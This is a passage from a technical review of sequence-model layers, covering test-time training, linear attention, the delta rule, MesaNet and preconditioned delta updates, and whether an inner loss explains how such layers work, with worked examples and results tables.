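Both systems train their state on the dot-product loss $-v_t^\top f(k_t)$ rather than squared error. When the state is a plain matrix, this is the linear loss that gives linear attention.

Liu and colleagues measured perplexity on books for a LaCT language model with 760 million parameters and ImageNet accuracy for a ViTTT classifier with 90 million. They also measured image quality, in decibels, for a LaCT model with 114 million parameters that predicts how a scene looks from a new camera position.

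### Four experiments

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues took a trained model, left its slow weights unchanged, and ran more inner gradient steps at inference. The inner loss fell, but perplexity and image quality got steadily worse. They argue that if the layer works by storing values accurately, a better fit should help, or at least do no harm.

The second experiment reversed the inner step, so that each update raised the inner loss. Every network was retrained from scratch with this change, so the slow weights could adapt to it. The networks did about as well as before, and two of the three did slightly better.

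The third experiment replaced the query with the key when reading from the state. This made little difference, although the paper notes that the same change would usually seriously harm performance in softmax attention, because each token would mostly attend to itself. The paper does not specify whether these networks were also retrained.

| Network | Perplexity (lower is better) | Image quality, dB | Accuracy, % |
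|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |

Finally, they collected keys and queries from every layer of the trained view-synthesis model and plotted them with t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional data in two dimensions that is designed to keep neighboring points close together. The keys and queries occupied clearly different regions, and so did the values and the outputs. Inner training fits the state only at the keys, so a query from another region gives the small network an input unlike any it was trained on.

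### Rewriting the update as linear attention

The paper's alternative account starts from algebra. Suppose the state is a network whose last layer is a matrix without a bias, $f(x) = B\,\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ stands for all the layers below. Let $\phi_t$ and $B_t$ be the two parts after token $t$. By the chain rule, a gradient step changes the last matrix by an outer product:

$$B_t = B_{t-1} + \hat v_t\,\hat k_t^\top, \qquad \hat k_t = \phi_{t-1}(k_t), \qquad \hat v_t = -\beta_t\,\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial f(k_t)}$$

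This is Theorem 5.1. The features of the key act as a new key, and the error signal at the output acts as a new value. Theorem 5.2 applies the step repeatedly and then reads with the query:

$$y_t = \Big(B_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t}\hat v_i\,\hat k_i^\top\Big)\,\hat q_t, \qquad \hat q_t = \phi_t(q_t)$$

The result has the form of linear attention with a starting state $B_0$. A third theorem adds momentum, which only multiplies each value by a factor. With a momentum of 0.5, for example, the first write has 1.5 times its original weight by the second token.

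Liu and colleagues use this form to explain their results. Extra inner steps change the transformed keys, values and queries, so these no longer match what the network learned to use. Gradient ascent flips the sign of $\hat v_t$, but the slow weights can compensate for this. Keys and queries enter the formula in different places, so they need not be similar. Even if $k_t$ is also used as the query, $\phi_{t-1}(k_t)$ and $\phi_t(k_t)$ differ because the hidden layers have changed in between.

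The theorems are correct, but they use "linear attention" in a broad sense. In ordinary linear attention, a token's key and value do not depend on what the state already contains. In the theorems, $\phi_{t-1}$ depends on every earlier token, and $\hat v_t$ may too. The delta rule also fits the formula, with the corrections $u_t$ from Yang's parallel version as the values, but it still corrects errors.

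The theorems also apply to the ordinary training of any network with a linear last layer, because that training adds up outer products in the same way, and such a network still learns. The rewriting is therefore compatible with both views, so the case against memorization has to come from the experiments.

### Removing the parts one at a time

If the optimization machinery matters, removing it should hurt. Liu's team simplified the networks in six cumulative steps and retrained them:

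| Change, added to those above it | Perplexity | Image quality, dB | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| 1. Update only the last layer of the state | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63 |
| 2. Stop rescaling the weights | 16.31 | 25.93 | 79.63 |
| 3. Replace the small network with one matrix | 16.23 | 25.71 | 79.39 |
| 4. Remove learned per-token write strengths | 16.12 | 25.70 | 79.39 |
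| 5. Remove momentum | 15.97 | 25.70 | 79.39 |
| 6. Remove orthogonalization | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54 |

When a step does not apply to a network, the table repeats the previous value. For ViTTT, the last step instead removes a normalization of the gradient.

The first step freezes the hidden layers while the network reads, so $\phi$ becomes a fixed function chosen by outer training. This gave the best result on all three tasks, so learning new features from the context was unnecessary for these networks and possibly harmful. Loo's group did find that a small network worked better than a matrix as the state, but that result was for ParaTTT, which trains its state on squared error.

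The sixth version is plain linear attention with a learned starting state. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) describes this endpoint as a single linear layer trained on an inner-product loss.

Reducing the model to plain linear attention raises perplexity to 16.80, about 2% above the original model's 16.43 and about 5% above the best version's 15.93. The 5% figure is the better estimate of how much plain linear attention worsens perplexity, since the original model contains parts that made it worse.

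Nearly all of that loss comes from the last step, removing orthogonalization, which raises perplexity by 0.83. Orthogonalization is also the part of LaCT that fits the rewriting least well, because LaCT orthogonalizes a sum of outer products, whereas the paper's formula orthogonalizes each outer product and then adds them. In the two-pair example, the state is a single row, so orthogonalizing it means scaling it to length one. The writes $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ already have length one, so orthogonalizing them separately and adding them gives $(1.6, 0.8)$. Adding them first and then orthogonalizing gives about $(0.89, 0.45)$. LaCT therefore becomes linear attention in the strict sense only when orthogonalization is removed.

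The simplifications are useful however one interprets them. Once $\phi$ is fixed and the rescaling is removed, the state is a sum, which a chip can compute for many chunks at once. The parallel form of the layer had up to four times the inference throughput of the same version run sequentially. With only the first two changes, the whole language model trained 1.19 times as fast.

### When a flipped sign makes no difference

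Gradient ascent is the most striking of the four experiments, but its result follows almost entirely from the choice of loss. With a dot-product loss and a matrix as the state, the two updates are

$$\text{descent: } S_{t-1} + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad \text{ascent: } S_{t-1} - \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

If outer training reverses the sign of the value matrix $W_V$, the ascent layer performs exactly the same update as the descent layer. The loss is proportional to the value $v_t$, so replacing $v_t$ with $-v_t$ reverses the gradient of every matrix in the state, even when the state has hidden layers.

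Every descent network therefore has an ascent twin that computes the same function. If the initial value weights are as likely to be positive as negative, and the values serve only this memory, training should favor neither twin, and the two rows in the table should differ only as much as two runs with different random seeds. If the values also feed the window attention, reversing the signs of the starting matrix $B_0$ and the memory's output gives the twin instead, though the symmetry at the start of training may be less exact. A defender of the memory view would predict the same result, since on that view the ascent network memorizes negated values.

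Descent and ascent differ by 0.24 in perplexity, 0.09 decibels and 0.27 percentage points, which also gives a rough idea of the noise. One pair of runs is a small sample, but several of the six simplification steps changed the scores by less than these differences.

Squared error has no such symmetry. Gradient ascent on the delta rule's loss gives

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(S_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top$$

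Reversing the value fixes the sign of $v_t$ but not the sign of $S_{t-1}k_t$, which comes from the state. For a key of length one, the two layers then return

$$\text{descent: } (1-\beta_t)\,S_{t-1}k_t + \beta_t v_t, \qquad \text{ascent, value reversed: } (1+\beta_t)\,S_{t-1}k_t + \beta_t v_t$$

The ascent layer adds more of the old value, whereas the delta rule removes part of it. Suppose the same key arrives four times with a value of 1, and the write strength is 1. The delta rule returns 1 each time, but the ascent layer returns 1, 3, 7 and 15. In the two-pair example, the ascent layer ends up returning 1.96 for the first key and 2.2 for the second, which is worse than linear attention's 1.6 for both.

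Outer training could nearly remove the unwanted term by making $\beta_t$ very small and the values correspondingly large, so that the layer approaches linear attention. A retrained ascent network might therefore still do reasonably well, but it could not use its writes to erase an old value. It would be revealing to test whether this network loses the delta rule's advantage in recall, but Liu and colleagues did not. They expect their results to extend to Titans, whose memory trains on squared error. The theorems do extend to it, but the explanation of the flipped sign does not.

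### What the other experiments can show

The dot-product loss also makes the experiment with extra steps weaker evidence, because a lower loss need not mean a more accurate memory. In the two-pair example, linear attention returns 1.6 for both keys, although the correct value is 1. Taking every inner step twice doubles the output to 3.2. The total dot-product loss falls from −3.2 to −6.4, while the squared error rises from 0.36 to 4.84. LaCT's rescaling stops the weights from growing in this way, but the loss still does not penalize overshooting the value.

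The researchers attribute the decline to a mismatch between training and inference, an explanation that someone who believes the layer memorizes could also accept. Loo and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to the number of refinement passes in ParaTTT, although these passes are not extra gradient steps. Models trained with two passes got worse when evaluated with more, and varying the number of passes during training made them less sensitive. Retraining the network with better inner optimization would be a fairer test of it. MesaNet, a successor to the Mesa layer, was trained this way and provides some contrary evidence.

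Replacing queries with keys has independent support. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, simplified a LaCT-style layer so that it reads with the key, using the weights from before the update. The loss rose from 2.818 to 2.819, a difference they treat as insignificant. They suggest that sliding-window attention may already supply enough local context.

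But reading with a key can still be retrieval. In the LaCT language model, tokens read from the state before their own chunk is added to it, which avoids the self-matching that makes replacing queries with keys harmful in softmax attention. If the state is a matrix, a token that reads with its key gets back the values of earlier tokens, weighted by how well their keys match its own. The result shows that the layer can work without a separate query, but not that it retrieves nothing.

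The t-SNE plot is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If we add the same vector to every query, and that vector is orthogonal to all the keys, the queries and keys form separate groups but their dot products don't change. A linear memory built from those keys therefore returns the same outputs as before. Unfamiliar queries are more of a concern with a nonlinear state, since the hidden layers can respond to them unpredictably. But the plot covers only the view-synthesis model, and directly measuring what the queries retrieve would be more informative.

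Perplexity may also be too insensitive a measure of memory in these language models. Loo and colleagues trained a 340-million-parameter LaCT model without its sliding-window attention, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 463, compared with about 25 to 27 for the other models. Low perplexity evidently depends heavily on the window. Liu's comparison has no version with the window but without the memory, so an increase of 0.37 could be a small or a large part of the memory's benefit.

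Models with almost the same loss can differ greatly in recall. *DeltaTTT* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares two delta-rule models on LaCT's architecture, one whose memory starts empty and one whose starting memory is learned. Their training losses were 1.971 and 1.969, but the first found a single fact planted in a long text 25% of the time and the second 41%. A similar test of Liu's ascent and linear-attention models would be more direct evidence of whether they memorize.

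Li's group also measured how well trained layers fit their own keys and values over a text of 32,000 tokens. The writes reduced the squared error by 71% in a delta-rule model with an empty starting memory, 76% in one with a learned starting memory, and 82% in DeltaTTT, which applies a delta rule to each of two layers. An empty memory returns zero, so its initial error is the average squared size of the values, and the final state accounts for 71% of it. The state therefore largely solves the inner problem in these models, although outer training could have made that problem meaningless. This does not show that the layer helps the network by solving it.

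Some of Li and colleagues' other results favor Liu's view. In a LaCT-style model with a nonlinear state, they compared the usual updates with a version that computed every gradient at the initial state, ignoring earlier writes. The model found the planted fact 28% of the time with the usual updates and 38% with the initial-state gradients. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of optimizing a nonlinear memory in one pass. DeltaTTT, which does take earlier writes into account, reached 50% on the same architecture. They also cite Liu's finding that a better inner fit need not improve the network, and they use reconstruction error only as a diagnostic alongside tests of the whole model.

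### Several losses for one update

There is a more general problem with explaining a layer by its inner loss, which is that the same layer can have several. Linear attention follows from the linear loss, from squared error at the empty state, and in fact from infinitely many others. Take any loss of the form

$$\ell_t(S) = h(S k_t) - v_t^\top S k_t$$

where $h$ is a function whose gradient is zero at zero. At the empty state the gradient of this loss is $-v_t k_t^\top$, whatever $h$ is. Setting $h = 0$ gives the linear loss, and $h(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y\rVert^2$ gives squared error, apart from a constant.

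These losses can have very different minima. For a single pair of numbers with key 1 and value 8, squared error is lowest when the state is 8. With $h(y) = \tfrac{1}{4}y^4$, the loss is lowest when the state is 2, and the linear loss has no minimum. Linear attention makes the same write in each case. On this account, it evaluates the gradient only at zero, so we cannot tell from its behavior which loss it is reducing.

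Slow weights can hide the choice of loss even when the memory does not start empty. Li and colleagues give the update for squared error with all gradients evaluated at a starting state $S_0$:

$$S_t = S_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta_i\,(v_i - S_0k_i)\,k_i^\top$$

Since $v_i = W_V x_i$ and $k_i = W_K x_i$, the term in brackets equals $(W_V - S_0W_K)\,x_i$. So this is linear attention with a different value matrix, which outer training could have learned directly.

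The ambiguity disappears if we require each token's update to be one ordinary gradient step, evaluated at the current state. Given the write strength, the update rule then determines the gradient at every possible state, and therefore the loss up to a constant. Under this requirement, the only possible loss is the linear loss for linear attention and squared error for the delta rule.

But the choice of algorithm is still open. For a key of length one, the delta rule's new state is also the exact minimizer of

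$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S - S_{t-1}\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert S k_t - v_t\rVert^2, \qquad \beta_t = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

where $\lVert S - S_{t-1}\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared changes to the state. A write strength of 0.5 corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. The same update is therefore half a step towards fitting the new pair, or the complete solution to a problem that balances fitting it against preserving the old state. An investigator who knows only the update cannot say which of these the layer is "really" doing. A loss becomes informative when it predicts something that could turn out false, such as a loss of recall under gradient ascent.

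### Next-token prediction as the inner loss

Tandon and colleagues also doubt that a long-context model needs to memorize keys and values, but they keep the inner optimization and change its loss. Their method, TTT-E2E, trains the state on next-token prediction, which is also the whole network's task.

The network is a transformer with sliding-window attention. Its state is the set of weights in some of its ordinary feed-forward layers, in the last quarter of the network. As the model reads, it predicts each token, compares the prediction with the token that arrives, and sends the error back through those layers. It makes one update for each batch of $b$ tokens:

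$$S_i = S_{i-1} - \frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{batch }i}\nabla\ell_t(S_{i-1})$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the cross-entropy loss on token $t$, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. The main experiments use batches of 1,000 tokens and a window of 8,000, so attention can cover the tokens that the state has not yet learned from. Outer training sets the initial weights so that the network predicts well after these updates. An extra feed-forward layer in each updated block stays fixed to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

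A toy version shows why the outer training matters. Tandon's group removed all attention from a small transformer, which left it with no information except the current token. When they trained its initial weights for test-time updates, it predicted almost as well as a transformer with full attention. The same updates barely helped after ordinary training, which didn't take them into account.

They also changed a key-value memory into TTT-E2E one step at a time, in 760-million-parameter models with a context of 8,000 tokens:

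| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Sliding-window attention alone | 2.827 |
| With a LaCT-style key-value memory | 2.818 |
| Reading with the key and the old weights | 2.819 |
| Next-token prediction as the inner loss | 2.806 |
| Fewer, larger updated layers (TTT-E2E) | 2.805 |

Changing the inner loss lowered the network's loss by 0.013, more than the 0.009 from adding the key-value memory. In models with 3 billion parameters, TTT-E2E kept its advantage over full attention as the context grew to 128,000 tokens, while Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet did not keep up. But TTT-E2E was poor at exact recall, finding a planted passkey 6% of the time at 128,000 tokens, compared with 99% for full attention. It also trained 3.4 times slower than full attention at a context of 8,000 tokens.

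Liu and colleagues exclude this kind of layer from their analysis, and their objections apply to it differently. The inner loss has no learned keys, values or queries, so they cannot be swapped, and keys and queries cannot be mismatched. The targets are the actual tokens of the text, and the network cannot reverse their sign. Gradient ascent would make the observed tokens less likely. Outer training might find initial weights that reduce the damage or exploit such updates, but no exact symmetry guarantees that the network would perform as well as with gradient descent.

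Each updated matrix can still be rewritten as a sum of outer products, with the error from next-token prediction as the value. That rewriting doesn't rule out training here, since the update is the same one pretraining uses.

Extra inner steps could still make the network worse by overfitting the latest batch. The inner loss would then fall on tokens the model has already read and rise on those that follow. An investigator could detect this from the inner loss alone, because the loss on each new batch, measured before the update, is also the network's test loss. This check does not work with a key-value loss, because fitting the values perfectly does not help predict the next word unless outer training has made those values useful.

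## Does solving the inner problem better improve the model?

If a layer works by fitting keys to values, fitting them more closely should make it work better. But if the inner loss is only a formula that happens to produce the update, the best solver of the inner problem won't necessarily give the best language model. Adding inner steps to Liu's trained models made them worse, but those models had been trained without the extra steps. Several groups have run the fairer test of training a network with a better solver from the start.

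### From one gradient step to an exact solution

Linear attention is the crudest of the solvers, followed by the delta rule. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (Tumma, Loo and Rus, 2026) proves that if the keys and queries are independent and uniform on the unit sphere, then after enough tokens the delta rule's output is on average at least as close to the exact least-squares answer as linear attention's.

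Longhorn, a recurrent layer from 2025, seems to go further, because it solves a problem exactly at every token. But the problem covers only the newest pair, plus a penalty for changing the state. The solution is

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \frac{\beta_t}{1+\beta_t\lVert k_t\rVert^2}\,(S_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top$$

If the keys have length one and all entries of the value share a single $\beta_t$ (Longhorn has a separate one for each entry), the exact solution to the one-token problem is the delta rule update, so solving the problem exactly gains little by itself.

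Longhorn's implementation is not exact either. It uses a faster approximation that leaves out the products between different entries of the key, as *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) describes. In the running example, the second pair has key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and value 1. If the state starts at $(1, 0)$ and $\beta = 1$, the exact solution returns 0.8 for this key and the approximation returns 0.99.

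A substantially better solver has to take the earlier pairs into account, as the Mesa layer does. In its current version the layer keeps two matrices and combines them when it reads:

$$G_t = \alpha_t G_{t-1} + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad C_t = \alpha_t C_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = G_t\,(C_t+\Lambda)^{-1}q_t$$

$G_t$ is the state of linear attention with a forget gate and a write strength. $C_t$ records how the keys overlap, with the same gates. $\Lambda$ is a learned diagonal matrix that penalizes large weights. The product $G_t(C_t+\Lambda)^{-1}$ minimizes the squared error over all the key-value pairs so far, plus the penalty. Each pair's squared error is multiplied by its write strength and by all the forget gates since.

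The solution is exact only for this penalized problem. Von Oswald's group kept every entry of $\Lambda$ above 0.25, a bound they chose by comparing training runs. For the two pairs, a penalty of 0.25 gives a state that returns 0.86 for both keys, where the correct value is 1. The squared-error loss is 0.018, slightly worse than the 0.015 of the gated delta rule in the earlier table. The designers accept a less accurate fit in exchange for numerical stability, because the penalty helps keep the matrix easy to invert.

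The original Mesa layer of 2023 shows that solving the inner problem exactly can still give poor results on language. The layer updated the inverse matrix token by token, and there was no known way to do this in parallel. Forget gates also made it unstable, because each gate value below 1 enlarges the inverse. Von Oswald and colleagues tested the layer without forget gates at about 400 million parameters. It trained ten times slower than the new version, and its perplexity was about 3.2 points higher, which they attribute to the missing gates.

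If that comparison used their runs on 15 billion tokens, the original layer's perplexity was about 16.6. In those runs, DeltaNet, the plain delta-rule model, reached 13.80 with one gradient step per token, and it also had no forget gate. The original layer probably did worse because exact least squares weights all past pairs equally, so each new pair changes the state less as the text grows. The delta rule favors recent tokens, which matter more in language.

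### Many iterations inside one layer

The new Mesa layer never computes the inverse. For each query it finds the vector $z$ that solves

$$(C_t+\Lambda)\,z = q_t$$

and then applies $G_t$ to it. The earlier construction for causal transformers refined a working vector towards the solution of a similar equation, with one step per layer. MesaNet, the network built from the new Mesa layers, runs all the steps inside one layer at one position. These iterations therefore run along neither axis of the grid.

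The solver is the conjugate gradient method. Each iteration picks a direction, moves $z$ the best distance along it, and chooses the next direction so that the new move does not undo the earlier ones. In exact arithmetic it finishes in at most as many iterations as the key has dimensions. For the two pairs, the query $(0, 1)$ and no penalty, two iterations are enough:

| Iterations | $z$ | Output |
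|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| 1 | (−0.75, 1.5625) | 0.05 |
| 2 | (−0.75, 2.125) | 0.5 |

With no iterations, $z$ is the query and the layer is linear attention. The first iteration moves the output from 0.8 to 0.05, which is further from the exact answer of 0.5. The method is guaranteed to bring $z$ closer to its solution by a certain measure of distance, but stopping partway can give a worse output than doing no iterations.

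Most of the computation in an iteration goes into multiplying $C_t$ by the current direction $p$. Ignoring the gates, that product is $\sum_i k_i(k_i^\top p)$, which is linear attention with the keys in place of the values and $p$ as the query, so the layer can reuse the fast parallel software for linear attention. The layer does roughly the arithmetic of gated linear attention multiplied by the number of iterations, which is 30 in the main experiments. Its training speed on current chips was still competitive with the other recurrent layers.

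### MesaNet against simpler updates

Von Oswald and colleagues trained models with 140, 440 and 940 million parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the layer that mixes tokens. They trained all the models on the same data in the same order and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The table gives average perplexity on six text collections and accuracy on six tasks that require finding a fact in the prompt, both after 50 billion training tokens.

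| Layer | Perplexity, 140M | 440M | 940M | Recall %, 140M | 440M | 940M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 20.62 | 16.05 | 14.03 | 28.1 | 36.5 | 39.6 |
| Delta rule | 20.49 | 16.00 | 14.05 | 27.8 | 35.2 | 40.5 |
| Gated delta rule | 20.35 | 15.79 | 13.87 | 27.8 | 36.0 | 39.5 |
| Mesa layer | 20.34 | 15.67 | 13.79 | 28.2 | 39.3 | 41.8 |
| Softmax attention | 19.89 | 15.66 | 13.79 | 43.0 | 50.0 | 52.3 |

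Among the three recurrent layers with a forget gate, those with better solvers have lower perplexity at every model size, but the differences are small. Replacing one gradient step with the full solution lowers perplexity by 0.6% in the largest model and by almost nothing in the smallest. At the largest size, the plain delta rule and gated linear attention have about the same perplexity, so a better loss helped about as much as a forget gate. The delta rule's advantage was clearer in Yang's comparison at 1.3 billion parameters.

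Recall should benefit most from a more accurate memory, but the evidence on recall is mixed. The Mesa layer scores 2 to 3 points higher than the gated delta rule at the two larger model sizes. However, the gated delta rule solves the inner problem better than gated linear attention and is no better at recall at any of the three sizes. Among models trained on only 15 billion tokens, the gated delta rule scored higher than the Mesa layer at the largest size, 39.3% to 38.6%.

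Solving the regression exactly does not remove the limits of a fixed-size state. The gap between the recurrent layers and softmax attention remains far larger than any gap among the recurrent layers, and it is widest when the fact is far back in the context. On FDA, where most of the answers are near the start of a document of about 2,000 tokens, the largest MesaNet scored 33% and the transformer 71%. On SQuAD, where the answers are mostly in the last 1,000 tokens, the two models scored about the same.

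Average perplexity also doesn't show where in the text each model does well. Most of the recurrent models beat the transformer on roughly the first 64 tokens and then fell behind, while MesaNet kept its advantage past the 512th token. MesaNet's solver may explain why its advantage lasted longer, because an exact solution can use an association after one appearance, while the delta rule may need several. The solver doesn't explain the early advantage, because the best model on the first 64 tokens was Hawk, a recurrent network whose state is a vector, with no matrix of keys and values to fit.

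The results on learning from examples in the prompt are also mixed. On two word-unscrambling tasks with 100 examples, the largest MesaNet averaged 10.1%, compared with 8.9% for the gated delta rule and 7.0% for the transformer. On translation with 50 examples, it scored slightly below the gated delta rule, and both scored far below the transformer.

The Mesa layer also has a larger state than a delta-rule layer, because it carries the overlap matrix $C_t$ as well as $G_t$. Some of its advantage could come from this extra storage rather than the solver. Varying the number of solver iterations avoids this problem, since the state size and the parameters stay the same.

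Von Oswald and colleagues trained a model with 30 solver iterations, then ran it with fewer. The loss rose, especially late in the text. In almost every layer, one or two heads (separate copies of the memory that run side by side) have an overlap matrix that becomes harder to invert as the text grows, and these heads need more iterations. The researchers also let each solve stop once its error fell below a threshold, and an average of about nine iterations matched the full 30.

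Like Liu's result, this one cannot distinguish between the two views, because in both cases the slow weights had adapted to a solver that the network no longer used. Running more than 30 iterations would change little, though, because the Mesa layer's problem has a single solution.

Then they trained 400-million-parameter models with fewer iterations from the beginning. The loss rose slightly, by about the same amount at every position, and rose substantially only at five iterations. This is the better test, and it favors the memory view because, with everything else equal, a better solution gave a better model, up to a point. But the outer training computes its gradients as if the solver had converged, so the gradients are wrong at five iterations, and this may cause some of the increase in loss. The researchers suggest training with a random number of iterations and differentiating through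 the steps actually taken, which would remove the problem.

### Preconditioned delta rules

A cheaper way to improve the solver is to keep the delta rule and change only the direction of the write. Tumma and colleagues prove that one delta-rule step per token gives the exact least-squares solution, with a small penalty $\lambda$ and no forgetting, if the layer replaces the key on the writing side:

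$$S_t = S_{t-1} - (S_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,\tilde k_t^\top, \qquad \tilde k_t = \frac{P_{t-1}k_t}{1+k_t^\top P_{t-1}k_t}, \qquad P_{t-1} = (C_{t-1}+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

In the example with two pairs, the state after the first token is $(1, 0)$ if $\lambda$ is negligible. The ordinary delta rule would write the error of 0.4 along $(0.6, 0.8)$, but the corrected write key is $(0, 1.25)$, which is orthogonal to the first key. Writing the error along the corrected key changes the state to $(1, 0.5)$, the exact solution, and the first key still returns 1.

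The Mesa layer is linear attention with the query corrected at read time. If the correction is exact, it gives the same output as the delta rule with a corrected write key. *DeltaNet-PC* (Morrill and Zemel, 2026) derives the delta rule's corrected write by minimizing a prediction-error energy over all past pairs. Its memory recalled sequences perfectly as long as the number of items did not exceed the memory's dimension.

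They claim no accuracy advantage over a DeltaNet trained in the ordinary way, which can also reach perfect recall. A better solver may not improve accuracy because outer training chooses the keys, and if those keys hardly overlap, a single delta-rule step is already close to exact.

The exact correction again needs an inverse matrix at every token. Tumma and colleagues therefore keep only the diagonal of the overlap matrix, which is a running sum of the keys' squared entries. The optimizer Adam makes a similar approximation. The diagonal version also solves the two-pair example exactly, but only because the first key lies along a coordinate axis. In a layer of a trained 340-million-parameter DeltaNet, the main directions of the overlap matrix were fairly well aligned with the axes, so the approximation is reasonable there.

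The layer they finally trained is further from the exact rule because the raw diagonal was hard to train. They gave the running sum learned gates and limited the correction of each entry to a factor between 2/3 and 1.5. In the example, a correction at those limits would turn the write key $(0.6, 0.8)$ into $(0.4, 1.2)$. With a write strength that fits the second pair exactly, reading with the first key then gives 1.13, compared with 1.24 under the delta rule, so the interference falls by almost half.

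The table gives average accuracies without and with the correction.

| Update | Parameters | Commonsense questions, % | Recall from the prompt, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta rule | 340M | 47.4 → 48.0 | 22.6 → 23.8 |
| Gated delta rule | 340M | 48.9 → 50.0 | 24.8 → 26.2 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 340M | 49.1 → 49.9 | 25.9 → 26.8 |
| Gated delta rule | 1B | 55.4 → 56.4 | 33.9 → 35.0 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 1B | 55.4 → 56.6 | 34.6 → 34.9 |

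All ten averages rise with the correction, which slows training by about 10% in the gated versions. The consistency is more impressive than the size of any one gain. The commonsense column is weak evidence about memory, though. More than half of the gated delta rule's gain at 1 billion parameters comes from one test, BoolQ, and in the MesaNet experiments a model whose attention covers only four tokens did almost as well on BoolQ as a full transformer. The recall column is more relevant, but the 1-billion-parameter models with the correction did worse on one of its tests, FDA.

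*OSDN* (2026) also rescales each entry of the write key, but it learns the scales while the text runs. Suppose the scales are $d_t$. After a write, the remaining error on the current pair is the old error multiplied by

$$1 - \beta_t\sum_j d_{t,j}\,k_{t,j}^2$$

This factor contains neither the state nor the value, which helps explain why the layer can compute its scales from the keys and gates alone, before it writes anything. It can then use the existing parallel software for the delta rule. The theory behind the method concerns a more general correction that depends on the current state. *OSDN* omits this correction because it would prevent the parallel computation.

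So the practical designs all stop short of the exact solution. Tumma and colleagues also look beyond the inner loss to explain why their correction helps recall. They point out that separate read and write keys give the layer more control over how much of the old state remains after each write. This explanation is about what the update can compute, and some updates are useful for reasons unrelated to fitting.

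### Gains that a better fit does not explain

The clearest case is parity, the task of reading a string of zeros and ones and reporting whether the number of ones so far is odd. Suppose a delta-rule layer stores the number 1 under a key $k$ of length one. At every 1 in the string it writes the value 0 under that key with a write strength of 2:

$$S_t k = (1-2)\,S_{t-1}k + 2\cdot 0 = -S_{t-1}k$$

The stored number changes sign at every 1 and stays the same at every 0, where the write strength is 0. For the string 1, 1, 0, 1, it starts at 1 and becomes −1, 1, 1 and −1, so its sign always gives the parity of the number of 1s read so far.

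None of these writes reduces the inner loss. The target is 0, and each write flips the layer's output from 1 to −1 or from −1 to 1, so the squared-error loss is 1/2 both before and after. A write strength of 1 would have reduced the loss to zero, but it would also have erased the only information the layer needs to store.

With write strengths between 0 and 1, such a memory cannot do the task. Each write then replaces the stored number with a weighted average of itself and the new value. Applying the same write to two different stored numbers therefore cannot reverse their order. But a 1 in the string has to reverse the order, because it swaps the state for "odd" with the state for "even".

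A delta-rule write multiplies the old state by $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$, which scales the part of the state along the key by $1-\beta_t$ and leaves the rest unchanged. This scale factor is an eigenvalue of the matrix, and it is negative when the write strength $\beta_t$ exceeds 1. *Unlocking state-tracking in linear RNNs through negative eigenvalues* (Grazzi et al., 2025) extended the eigenvalue range of such layers to include negative values. Von Oswald and colleagues report that this change enabled layers such as Mamba and the gated delta rule to solve parity and some other tasks that require tracking a changing state.

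DeltaProduct, by Siems and colleagues (2025), extends the idea by taking several delta-rule steps per token, each with its own key, value and write strength. One step of strength 2 with the key $(1, -1)/\sqrt 2$ swaps the two entries of a state. Cycling three entries takes two swaps, so it needs two steps per token. Siems and colleagues reported better state tracking and language modeling than with DeltaNet.

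Taking more gradient steps per token helps only because the steps use different keys. If they all used the same key and value, they would amount to one step with a different write strength. The benefit therefore does not come from solving any single token's problem more accurately.

The conflict between fitting and tracking is most direct in MesaNet. Its write strength stays between 0 and 1, so von Oswald and colleagues tried to solve parity with forget gates between −1 and 1 instead. In gated linear attention, a gate of −1 flips the sign of the whole state. In the Mesa layer, it also gives past pairs a negative weight in the inner loss, so the loss falls as the errors on those pairs grow. The inner problem may then have no minimum for the solver to find.

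The researchers solved this by making the penalty very large. When the entries of $\Lambda$ are 49 or more, $(C_t+\Lambda)^{-1}$ is close to a fixed matrix regardless of the keys, so the layer stops solving its inner problem and behaves almost like gated linear attention. A two-layer MesaNet with this setting and negative gates, trained on strings of 40 bits, solved parity perfectly. The researchers call this solution more a bug than a feature because it wastes the solver's computation.

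The inner loss measures only how well a state returns stored values, not how well it transforms them. A better solver can therefore improve recall without helping with parity. On ordinary text, results from the retrained models suggest that a closer fit helps a little, provided the layer can also forget.

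## Can the steps across layers have an explicit loss too?

Steps across layers can also have an explicit loss. Several recent models apply an explicit update rule across layers, and their losses are as easy to state as the delta rule's. The delta rule's loss is explicit because its designers wrote it down, whereas researchers have had to infer one for the layers of an ordinary transformer. This difference comes from how the models were designed, so it doesn't show that optimization across tokens is easier to describe than optimization across layers.

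### The delta rule from layer to layer

In the ordinary residual stream, each layer only adds its output $\delta^{(l)}$ to the vector $x^{(l-1)}$ that it receives. (The formulas here are for a single position, so they omit the index $t$.) If we hold $\delta^{(l)}$ fixed, this addition is a gradient step of size one on the loss $-\delta^{(l)\top}x$. Like the linear loss for linear attention, this loss has no minimum. We can write such a loss whatever the layer computes, so we learn nothing about the layer from it.

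Addition has a practical drawback too. To replace something that an earlier layer wrote, a layer must work out how much of it the stream already contains and output the difference. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Delta Learning*, build that comparison into the update:

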